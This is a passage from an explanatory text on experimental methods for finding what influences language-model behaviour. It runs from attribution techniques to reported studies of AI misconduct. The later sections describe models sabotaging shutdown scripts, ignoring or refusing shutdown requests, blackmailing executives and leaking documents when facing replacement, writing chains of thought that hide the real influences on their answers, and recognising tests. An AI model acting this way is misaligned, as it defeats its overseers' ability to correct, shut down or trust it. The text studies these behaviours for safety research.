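Contreras and colleagues found that descriptive analysis identified the absence of a cause more accurately than its presence. In Lerman and Iwata's study, it helped to show whether self-injury was related to other people at all, but for five of the six participants it pointed to both attention and escape and couldn't distinguish between them. Contreras and colleagues also found that structured descriptive assessments predicted the experimental result better. In these, as in an experiment, the observer arranges some of the circumstances, such as when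 a task begins, but leaves people to respond as they normally would.

All these comparisons treat the experiment as correct, but a stranger in a clinic may not provoke the same behaviour as a teacher in a classroom. The study by Martens and colleagues used the participant's own teacher or an experimenter of the same sex to run the test conditions, which may be why it found two matches out of three, but the sample is far too small to show this.

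Experiments also take time, about five hours for a typical analysis. But a brief version takes one hour, and Wightman and colleagues report that it identified the same main cause as the full version in 68% of 53 cases. If the behaviour is dangerous, the therapist can measure how long it takes to occur and end the session at the first instance. These options make time and danger weaker reasons to rely on observation alone. They are weaker still for a language model, where a test may take seconds and injure nobody.

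### Asking the system for its reasons

Unlike many of these patients, a language model can give reasons for what it did. If those reasons were accurate, the refund experimenter could ask the assistant what influences its decisions and skip most of her tests.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and then added a feature that should not have affected the answer. In one version, the worked examples in the prompt all had "A" as the correct answer. In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, so the added features were influencing the answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest gave plausible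 arguments for the wrong option.

Those models are now old, and neither was specially trained to reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the exercise on models that were. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer included in the question's metadata. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

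In these experiments the hint is a known intervention point, since adding it changes the answer. Someone who looked for it by reading a single chain of thought would have missed it in most cases. Reading many might have worked better, because she would probably notice a feature that appears in a quarter of them.

The result also depends on how hard the hint is to use. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any written working. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through several steps to use them, and found that the reasoning then almost always showed the hint in use. This suggests that a chain of thought is more informative about influences that the model needs to write down in order to use than about simple ones. But the features that an experimenter can most easily change, such as a word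 or a tone, are often simple. These figures all come from models of 2025 or earlier and may not hold for newer ones.

Hint experiments detect explanations that omit a real cause. An explanation can also name a false one, as when the refund assistant writes that it approved a claim because the customer was courteous. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) devised a measure that covers both errors. They use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms, and to write versions of the question with a concept removed or altered. They estimate each concept's effect from the change in the answers, then correlate these effects with how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. A high score means that the explanations cite the influential concepts and leave out the rest.

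On questions designed to reveal social bias, they found cases in which a person's identity affected the answer but the explanation cited something else, such as the person's behaviour. On medical questions, they found explanations that were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The measure depends on the second model changing only one feature of a text at a time, which is as hard for that model as for anyone else. Using the measure to decide whether to trust an explanation also requires the experimenter to first measure the effects she wanted to learn from the explanation.

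### Do models have inside knowledge of themselves?

A model's explanation of its behaviour might be unreliable because the model has no access to what caused that behaviour, or because it has access but was never rewarded in training for reporting it. In the second case, better training could help. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe an encouraging result by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to classify things using randomly chosen weights for each feature. The models could then accurately report the weights, which could not have been guessed from general knowledge because they were random. Binder and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information.

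Singh and colleagues are sceptical of stronger claims. They re-examined an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic (2025) that used steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", and in some trials he added the pattern of activations for a concept. The models sometimes reported the injection and rarely reported one that had not happened.

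However, a model might only need to detect something unusual to report an injection correctly. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and put text in the prompt stating that the model was obsessed with some concept. They couldn't access the Claude model Lindsey had tested, so they used open-weight models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced his finding, but they also reported injected thoughts when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the models could answer that the prompt was the cause, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

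In other experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models could have predicted the labels from the input alone, without using any information about their own states.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, in which a model represents its own internal states as such, though they don't claim that models lack it. Someone who wants to manipulate a model doesn't need it to introspect in this sense. Plunkett's models may have been drawing on stored facts about themselves instead of observing their own processing, but the weights they reported would be just as useful for manipulating them.

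The refund experimenter does need to know whether the model's account is better than an outsider's guess. Song and colleagues have proposed a standard along these lines, that a model's report should be more reliable than any that a third party could produce with the same computation or less. She can apply it easily by asking the assistant which features of a request affect its decisions, then showing a different model some sample requests and asking it the same question about the assistant. If both reply "a receipt, proof of the fault and a polite tone", the answer probably reflects only what sounds reasonable in a refund policy. If only the assistant mentions legal threats, their effect is worth testing first.

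### What description is good for

An experimenter who skips observation will waste a lot of queries. She has to decide what counts as a refund before she can measure what changes the refund rate, and reading 50 of the assistant's replies may turn up unclear cases, such as store credit or a promise that a colleague will be in touch. The log also shows that impolite customers get refunds less often at this shop (34% against 74%), a difference she needs to explain even though rudeness isn't the cause.

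Observation and self-report can supply candidate intervention points. Brosh describes how Mace and Lalli (1991) used them this way with a person who had bizarre speech. They observed the person, formed hypotheses about what maintained the speech, and tested these by experiment. The treatment they based on the results reduced the speech. In a related study of three students, observation left two possible explanations for one student's behaviour, and the experiment confirmed only one. A plan that addressed both would have been needlessly complicated or ineffective.

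Finally, the average effect of a threat depends on how many customers have receipts, and she won't learn that from her tests. In the log, 45% of requests come without a receipt. If legal threats became common among all the shop's customers, the refund rate would rise by about 36 percentage points (0.8 × 0.45), even though the log contains no threats.

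## How are intervention points searched for systematically?

A customer sends the refund assistant a request with a receipt, a legal threat and polite wording, and gets the refund. The experimenter wants to know which of the three features caused it. She drew these candidates from the log and the assistant's own account. All the methods for testing them edit the request and compare the replies. The methods differ in which edits they make and how they turn the results into a score, and they give different answers on this request.

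### Matched pairs and random replies

The simplest method estimates the average effect directly. The experimenter writes many requests in two versions, with and without the feature, sends each version once, and subtracts the refund rate without the feature from the rate with it. A hundred pairs require 200 queries.

Pairing removes the noise caused by differences between requests. Say that half of the requests have receipts, nobody makes threats, and she is testing polite wording, which has no effect. If she compares 100 polite requests with 100 different impolite ones, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, partly because one group may happen to contain more receipts. If she compares two versions of the same 100 requests, the standard error is 4.2 points. Without pairing, she would need nearly three times as many requests for the same precision. She should also prefer new requests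 to repeats, since she would learn about only one request by sending the same pair 100 times.

The randomness of the replies remains. Take a feature that raises the chance of a refund from 50% to 60%, and 100 replies to each version. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.07,

or seven points, so the observed difference could easily be anything from −4 to 24 points. By the usual standard, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 14 points here. This feature would pass in only three experiments out of ten, and she would need nearly 400 replies per version to raise that to eight out of ten. The experiments that do pass with 100 replies all overstate the effect, because they need to show 14 points when the truth is 10.

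Testing many features also produces false positives. If she tests 40 useless features by the same standard, about two will pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does is 87%. She could demand stronger evidence by dividing the permitted error rate of 5% by 40 (the Bonferroni correction). But with 100 replies per version, a feature would then have to change the refund rate by about 23 points to pass, and she would miss most effects of moderate size. She usually needs fewer replies if she treats the first round as a shortlist and retests the features that passed on new queries. The new estimates also avoid the overstatement that comes from selecting features for their large measured effects.

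### Removing one feature at a time

In the request that got the refund, either the receipt or the threat alone is enough to keep the chance of a refund at 0.9, and politeness has no effect. Removing one feature at a time therefore gives each feature a score of 0. Someone who read these scores as measures of importance would conclude that nothing in the request mattered, but removing the receipt and the threat together lowers the chance to 0.1.

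The scores' total is instead too high when an effect requires several features together. If another assistant granted refunds only to requests with both a receipt and an order number, removing either one would produce a drop of 0.8. The scores would then add up to 1.6, twice the difference to be explained.

She can also start from the bare request and add one feature at a time, which gives an effect of 0.8 for both the receipt and the threat, and 0 for politeness. Removal and addition each take one version per feature plus a starting version, so ten features need 22 versions. A feature that has different effects in the two runs must interact with another feature, though she still has to find out which.

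### The smallest change that flips the output

Another approach is to look for the smallest edit that would have changed the decision. White and d'Avila Garcez trace this to Wachter and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017 mainly to help people affected by automated decisions. The explanation takes the form "the system gave score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other values, with everything else the same, it would have given score p′". To find the new values, a program minimises the size of the change, measured for instance by the number of features altered, while requiring that the decision flips.

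For the successful request, the smallest change that makes a refusal likely is to remove both the receipt and the threat. For the bare request, two changes tie for smallest, because adding either a receipt or a threat makes a refund likely. A program that reports only one may leave out the one the customer can use. The search is short if a single edit is enough, but ten features also give 45 pairs and 120 triples to try. With a random system, the experimenter also has to define a flip as a change in the chance of a refund, say from below to above 50%. One reply can't establish that, because the bare request gets a refund one time in ten with no edit.

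A review by Karimi and colleagues covered sixty programs of this kind. Many of them search only for changes that a person could make and that would result in a plausible case. In later work, Karimi and colleagues objected that the programs don't account for how features depend on each other in the world. Mr Jones, who needs to earn $35,000 to get his loan, might have to change employers to do so, and the bank might then count his short time in the new job against him.

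### Local surrogates and Shapley values

LIME, one of the two popular tools that Sani and colleagues criticised, removes or replaces random subsets of an input's features, runs the system on each version, and fits a simple equation to the results. The equation is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the system. It is local because it applies to one input and is fitted with more weight on versions close to that input. The user decides how many versions to sample, which determines how many times the system must be run.

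If the experimenter gives equal weight to all eight versions of the request, the best linear equation is

chance of a refund ≈ 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.4L.

The receipt and the threat each score 0.4, and politeness scores 0. The equation is off by 0.2 for every version, and it gives the full request a 110% chance of a refund. The scores also depend on the weights. If each removed feature cuts a version's weight to a ninth, the receipt and threat scores fall to 0.08. As she concentrates the weight on the original request, they approach the zeros she got by removing one feature at a time.

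Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. She starts with an empty request, adds the features in some order, and credits each one with the change that follows when she adds it. She then averages the credits over all possible orders. If v(S) is the chance of a refund when the request contains only the features in S, the value for feature i out of n is

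φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that lacks i. Three features have six possible orders. The receipt gets 0.8 in the three where it comes before the threat and 0 in the other three, so its value is 0.4. The threat also gets 0.4, and politeness gets 0. The values always add up to the difference between the full request and the empty one, which is 0.8.

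But no edit to either request changes the chance by 0.4. Adding a receipt to the empty request raises it by 0.8, and removing the receipt from the full request doesn't change it. White and d'Avila Garcez make a similar point about SHAP, the other popular tool. Its scores are Shapley values, which don't directly give the effect of changing a feature. The scores also depend on the starting point. If that is a request with only a receipt, the full request is no more likely to succeed, so there is no difference to divide among the features and each gets 0. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, so in practice programs sample the subsets.

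### Factorial experiments

In a factorial experiment, the experimenter varies all the features together and sends every combination. For this assistant that means the eight-row table and its 800 queries, from which she can recover the whole equation, with the interaction as its last term:

chance of a refund = 0.1 + 0.8R + 0.8L − 0.8RL.

She can calculate all the other scores from this equation.

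Each reply also contributes to the estimate for every feature. The estimate of the receipt's average effect compares 400 replies with it to 400 without, and has a standard error of 2.1 points. If she had divided the same 800 queries among the bare request and three versions with one feature added to each, she would be comparing 200 replies with 200, and the standard error would be 3 points.

Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no features means 1,024 versions, or more than 100,000 queries at 100 replies each. A fractional experiment sends only some of the combinations, but this mixes effects together. Suppose she sends just four versions: the bare request, one with a receipt and polite wording, one with a threat and polite wording, and one with a receipt and a threat. The polite versions get refunds 90% of the time and the others 50%, so politeness seems to add 0.4, as much as a receipt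 or a threat. Although each feature is present in two versions and absent from two, she has actually measured the interaction between the receipt and the threat, because in this design a request is polite only when it contains exactly one of them.

Larger fractions can avoid this particular confusion by mixing the effects of single features only with interactions among many features, on the assumption that these interactions are small. If no interaction involves more than two features, the effects of ten features can be described with only 56 numbers (a constant, 10 single effects and 45 pairwise interactions).

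### When methods disagree

The results for the successful request look like this:

| Method | Receipt | Threat | Politeness | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | Did the refund depend on this feature alone? |
| Add one to the bare request | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Would this feature be enough by itself? |
| Smallest change | Remove | Remove | Keep | What is the least edit that would make a refusal likely? |
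| Linear surrogate, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | How much does this feature add, averaged over all versions? |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | What is this feature's share of the gap between this request and an empty one? |
| Factorial experiment | 0.8 without a threat, 0 with one | 0.8 without a receipt, 0 with one | 0 | How does the chance of a refund depend on all three? |

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose that people should trust an explanation more if different methods produce it. They add that the methods can all agree and still be wrong, so each method must first give consistent results on closely related cases. The first proposal needs a qualification, because methods that answer different questions can disagree without either being wrong, as removal and Shapley values do about the receipt. The surrogate and the Shapley values agree, yet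 both leave out what a customer would most like to know, that he needs only one of the two.

Schuster and Boge also point out that for real systems there is usually no known right answer to compare an explanation with. An experimenter can still use the scores to predict what will happen under new edits, and then make the edits. The usual measure, often called faithfulness, is

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − actual)² / Σ(actual − average)².

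It equals 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and less than 0 for worse ones. On the eight versions of the request, the linear surrogate gets 0.67. If she instead predicts by adding Shapley values to the chance for an empty request, she gets 0.33. The scores are the same in both cases, but she now starts from 0.1 instead of 0.3. If a photograph of the fault were also enough for a refund, the surrogate would get 0.43 and the Shapley values −0.90.

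Similarly, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that in earlier tests on language models, SHAP had an R² below zero and did much worse than a linear equation fitted to the results. This is a reason not to use Shapley values to predict the effects of edits, though they may still be a fair way to divide credit.

### Long inputs

A prompt may contain a hundred sentences, any of which the experimenter could delete. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts the linear surrogate to this case. The program deletes about half the sentences at random, computes the probability that the model would still give its original reply, and repeats this with other random deletions. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so the equation can't predict a probability above 100%. It then fits the equation with LASSO, a method that penalises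 large weights and sets most of them to zero.

LASSO saves queries when only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. The program needed 32 deletions to find the two sentences mainly responsible, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal by using a smaller model to discard most of the candidates first.

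ContextCite measures the probability of the original wording. If an edit leads the refund assistant to approve the claim in different words, the score changes even though the decision doesn't. The experimenter can reduce this problem by fixing the start of the reply and measuring only the word "approved", if the supplier allows it. ContextCite's linear equation also can't represent how sentences work together or duplicate each other.

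*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations of features that methods scoring each word separately would miss. In "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods treat "never" and "fails" as two positive words, although only the combination is positive. SPEX can search among as many as 1,000 features, while older methods that try every combination are limited to about 20.

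It can do this because most combinations don't matter. A Fourier transform rewrites any table of results as a sum with one term for each subset of the features. For the refund assistant, the constant term is 0.7, and the receipt, the threat and the pair of them each have a term of size 0.2. The four terms that involve politeness are zero. Adding seven more irrelevant features would raise the number of terms to 1,024, but only four would be nonzero.

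SPEX tests a small fraction of the possible deletions, which mixes terms just as the four-version experiment did. Few terms are large, so most mixtures contain at most one of them. SPEX then repeats the tests with shifted deletion patterns. Each shift reverses the sign of some terms, depending on which features they involve, so the sequence of signs identifies the features behind each large term. Engineers use the same mathematics to recover messages from noisy channels.

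On film reviews and two sets of reading questions, SPEX predicted the effects of deletions up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. In one question with 128 sentences of background, the most important three-way combination SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also ran SHAP and SPEX on the same mistake by GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. According to SHAP, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error. SPEX attributed it to a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one. Both results are hypotheses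 about what to change, and the obvious test would be to describe the same situation without those words and see whether the model answers correctly.

SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a prompt with 100 features, and it can fail if many combinations matter. Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which needs about a tenth as many queries. They noticed that when a combination is important, its smaller parts usually are too. On average, more than 80% of the subsets formed by dropping one feature from an important combination were also important. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees to the results of random deletions, because trees are good at building up such combinations step by step. It then reads the important terms off the trees.

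The evidence for that pattern came from small samples of two tasks, with fairly small models that classify reviews or match images to captions. The pattern also may not hold everywhere. If an assistant granted refunds only to requests that included either a receipt or a threat, but not both, neither feature would have an effect on average, and ProxySPEX could overlook the pair. All three programs also analyse one prompt at a time, but a sentence that mattered in one conversation becomes an intervention point only if similar sentences matter in others.

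### Edits written by a language model

Deleting words works for features expressed in particular words, but politeness is spread over a whole text. Experimenters therefore often have a language model rewrite the text, as Matton and colleagues did, but the model rarely changes only the requested feature.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RATE* with reward models, which developers use to score replies in training. They took film reviews and added spelling mistakes to those that began with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to change how each review began. One misspelt review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began with a consonant and scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so the new first letter might not explain the two-point rise.

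They correct for this by rewriting each text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. RATE compares the first rewrite with the second and ignores the original, so any change the rewriter makes in both directions cancels out. As the researchers added more spelling mistakes, the estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while those from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

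The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is plausible for spelling but not for length, since a rewriter will usually add words to make a request polite and cut words to make it blunt. Rewriting twice would not remove that difference in length.

The second assumption is that the side effects don't interact with the feature. Suppose the experimenter asks for a version of the successful request without the receipt, and the rewriter also removes the legal threat. The chance of a refund falls to 0.1. When the rewriter puts the receipt back, the chance returns to 0.9, so RATE's estimate of the effect is 0.8. In the original request, which had a threat, removing the receipt would have had no effect.

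If the twice-rewritten requests get different results from the originals, the rewriter has changed something besides the feature. Matching results are less informative because the side effects of the two rewrites may cancel out, so she should also read a sample of the rewrites.

### Automated investigators

All the methods so far start from a list of features that someone has to think of. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates part of that work. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. A language model called the auditor then sets up the scenario, invents documents and tools for the model under test, and talks to it over many turns. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript, by default on 36 scales such as deception of the user. A pilot tested 14 models on 111 scenarios with five different auditors,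 which produced 555 transcripts for each model.

Researchers can use Petri to find a behaviour, but they need a further experiment to find what controls it. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported a fictional employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. They identified four factors that might have prompted this and varied them in controlled comparisons on several models. Three had substantial effects, while the fourth had a measurable effect on only two of the models.

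These comparisons are less controlled than editing a fixed text. The researchers change the auditor's instructions, but the auditor also adapts to what the other model does, so the two sets of conversations may differ in more than the factor being tested. An auditor that can retry will also find more of any behaviour that occurs at random, just as the refund experimenter would if she kept resending a request until it succeeded. It is safer to let the auditor find a scenario, fix its text, and run it many times with and without the factor.

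The judge's scores contain errors. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did. Researchers can compensate for random errors by using more transcripts, and constant leniency cancels out when they compare two versions of a scenario on the same model. But leniency towards one family of models distorts comparisons between companies.

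Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, measures one behaviour in depth. The researcher names the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios and reports how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Its scores correlate strongly with the researchers' own labels. In Anthropic's tests, Bloom also distinguished ordinary Claude models from versions instructed to behave oddly for nine of ten oddities, all except self-promotion. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a large, deliberate difference, but weaker evidence that it can detect the subtle differences that changing a single feature might produce.

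Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made its scenarios more realistic and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models recognised the test, as judged from what they wrote, by a median of 47.3%. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because opportunities for such actions now came later and among more routine material, so some models missed them. Because the rewrite changed the placement of these opportunities as well as the realism of the scenarios, the drop in drastic actions is weak evidence about the effect of realism itself.

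Petri 3.0 has an add-on, *Dish*, that tests a model inside real coding software, with that software's own instructions and tools. Anthropic has also combined Petri with Bloom, and it has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in the hope that people will regard the results as neutral. The researcher's role has changed less. In the original release, Anthropic's researchers found that models were good at varying a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones, and they advised people to keep supplying the hypotheses.

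## What have input experiments shown about language models?

In July 2025, the research group Palisade reported that some language models had disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. A model might do this because it has some drive to survive, gives too much weight to finishing its task, or has unclear instructions. The behaviour looks the same in all three cases, so several groups tried to separate the explanations by changing the prompt.

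### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, gave each model simple maths problems on a computer that it operated by typing commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

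Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model can't finish the problems if it lets the computer shut down. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, which reduced the sabotage. But codex-mini, an OpenAI coding model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Moving the instruction from the user's message to the standing instructions made sabotage more common. OpenAI trains its models to give standing instructions priority, so people relying on the company's stated design would have expected less sabotage.

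Rajamanoharan and Nanda carried out a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version, the model requests each problem with a command. On its third request, it learns that the next one will trigger the shutdown, and it complies by making that request anyway. They ran each condition 1,000 times:

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
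|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers came up with the third condition by reading Gemini's chain of thought. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in the second condition, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. If that was the real reason, compliance should rise when the instructions settle the conflict, and also when the work is already done and no conflict exists. It rose in both cases. The clarified instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, which the researchers had not used when writing the instructions.

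The clarified instructions also told Gemini how to comply, because it had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether, interpreting this as what a shutdown required. The last 16 points could therefore come from either the statement of priority or the explanation of what to do. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted any response other than an immediate request for the next problem. This difference probably explains why Gemini complied every time in Palisade's study and 84% of the time in DeepMind's. Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well in DeepMind's set-up than DeepMind's own, although both stated the priority plainly.

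Both teams also tested for a survival drive by raising the stakes. Palisade told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, and resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. DeepMind's warning about replacement had no effect. Both results could hold if the effect of a warning depends on the instructions it is added to. DeepMind added its warning only to instructions that already produced full compliance, where a weak preference for survival would not show up. Adding it to the second condition, where there was room for compliance to fall, would have been more informative. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference may exist, and claim only that this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

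In the comments on their post, a critic argued that a model which avoids shutdown in order to finish its task is doing exactly what theorists had feared. Because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, the critic expected the same reasoning to recur in many situations, and said nobody could write an instruction against every harmful act it might lead to. One reply was that if a model takes its goals from the prompt, the prompt can also set limits on them. Both sides expect that clear instructions would stop this particular behaviour, so the shutdown results don't show which side is right. They disagree about whether a general instruction, such as never to do anything the user would object to, would also prevent harmful acts that it doesn't name.

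Developers train reasoning models on tasks that a program grades automatically, and a commenter on Palisade's post suspected that the models were acting as if they were still being graded. He rewrote the prompt to say that the model would earn points for the shutdown once it had received notice of one. He refined the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, then tried it on o3, which resisted in none of 100 runs. This is good evidence that his description was useful, because he had not used o3 to refine the prompt. It is weaker evidence that the models really represent a grader internally, since the new prompt also removed several ambiguities about the task.

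Palisade's later paper covered 13 models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time without an instruction to comply. A plain instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the shutdown mattered more than the task, but only 2% when told that it took priority over everything else. Thorstad infers that the problem lies largely with one model. For controlling models, the more useful lesson is that a wording chosen by testing o3 and GPT-5 would have failed on Grok 4 most of the time.

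A participant in a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated part of the work with Palisade's code. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger test. With DeepMind's instructions, it never resisted, although a true rate of 3% could also produce no resistance in 100 runs.

### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

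The preceding experiments all used the same artificial maths test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted shutdown requests into recordings of models doing programming work. It tested seven recent models on two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real conversations between developers and a coding assistant. It inserted each of six differently worded requests at ten points in every recording, for 63,000 tests in total.

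The models ignored or refused 0.8% of requests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in the real conversations. These low rates come from a set-up in which the model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its operator. The researchers also ran the tests without this check. The table below gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column shows the number of fake requests, planted in files that the model had to read, that made it stop.

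| Model | Genuine requests not followed, with check | Genuine requests not followed, no check | Fake requests followed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

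The signature check is effective for most of these models, but not for DeepSeek. The researchers added the check together with the name of a trusted operator and a reminder that the model could verify the request, so we can't tell from the comparison which part made the difference. The last column matters when choosing a model for its obedience, because without a check, Gemini followed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the fake ones. Qwen ignored every fake request, along with nearly half of the genuine ones.

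The effect of wording depended on the task. Without the check, models most often ignored a request that cited the token budget (20.6% on one benchmark and 31.1% on the other) and least often ignored one from a human overseer (0.9% and 3.1%). With the check, the wording that did worst was different in each of the three collections.

These experiments also test the earlier explanation in a new case. If models resist in order to finish a task, they should comply readily when someone cancels it. The cancellation message produced the least resistance in all three collections when the check was in place, but the overseer's message did better without it. The explanation also leaves out an important factor, suspicion. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the responses that failed to comply called the request suspicious, which had not happened in the maths test. Stated reasons can be wrong, as the hint experiments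 showed, but it makes sense that a way to verify requests would reduce resistance that comes from suspicion.

### Goal conflict and threats

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025 tried to separate two possible causes of harmful behaviour. Sixteen models worked as email assistants in a fictional company. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and in others, the company was about to replace the model. In the results that drew the most attention, models blackmailed the executive behind the replacement in 79% (DeepSeek-R1; Fortune, 2025) to 96% of runs.

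Either factor alone could be enough. Lawfare emphasised that a conflict of goals was sufficient for subterfuge, and VentureBeat reported that all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least occasionally when their goals conflicted with the company's. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement by a model with the same goals. With neither factor present, nearly all of them behaved normally. The refund assistant responds to receipts and legal threats in roughly the same way.

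Such results may be misleading if researchers search for a scenario that produces bad behaviour and then analyse the one they found. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, call this circular analysis. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, and the model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the version. If she runs each version 20 times, there is a 79% chance that the model will misbehave in at least three runs (15%) of at least one version. She picks that version, removes the threat, and sees the rate fall back to about 5%, so the threat appears to have tripled the rate even though it had no effect.

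Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, designed a larger experiment to avoid this. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They then varied 12 factors independently and at random, and collected more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. If no model ever misbehaved in a scenario, they revised it and tested the revisions on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so that their choice of revisions would not favour one hypothesis.

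Six of the factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an AI that pursues its own goals. These included goal conflict, a threat to the AI, and human review of its actions. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to avoid misbehaviour. The researchers estimated the effects with the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

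where p is the chance of misbehaviour, b is a starting level for each model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one factor. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds. Changes in odds suit rare behaviour better than changes in percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 5% is much more striking than one from 50% to 54%.

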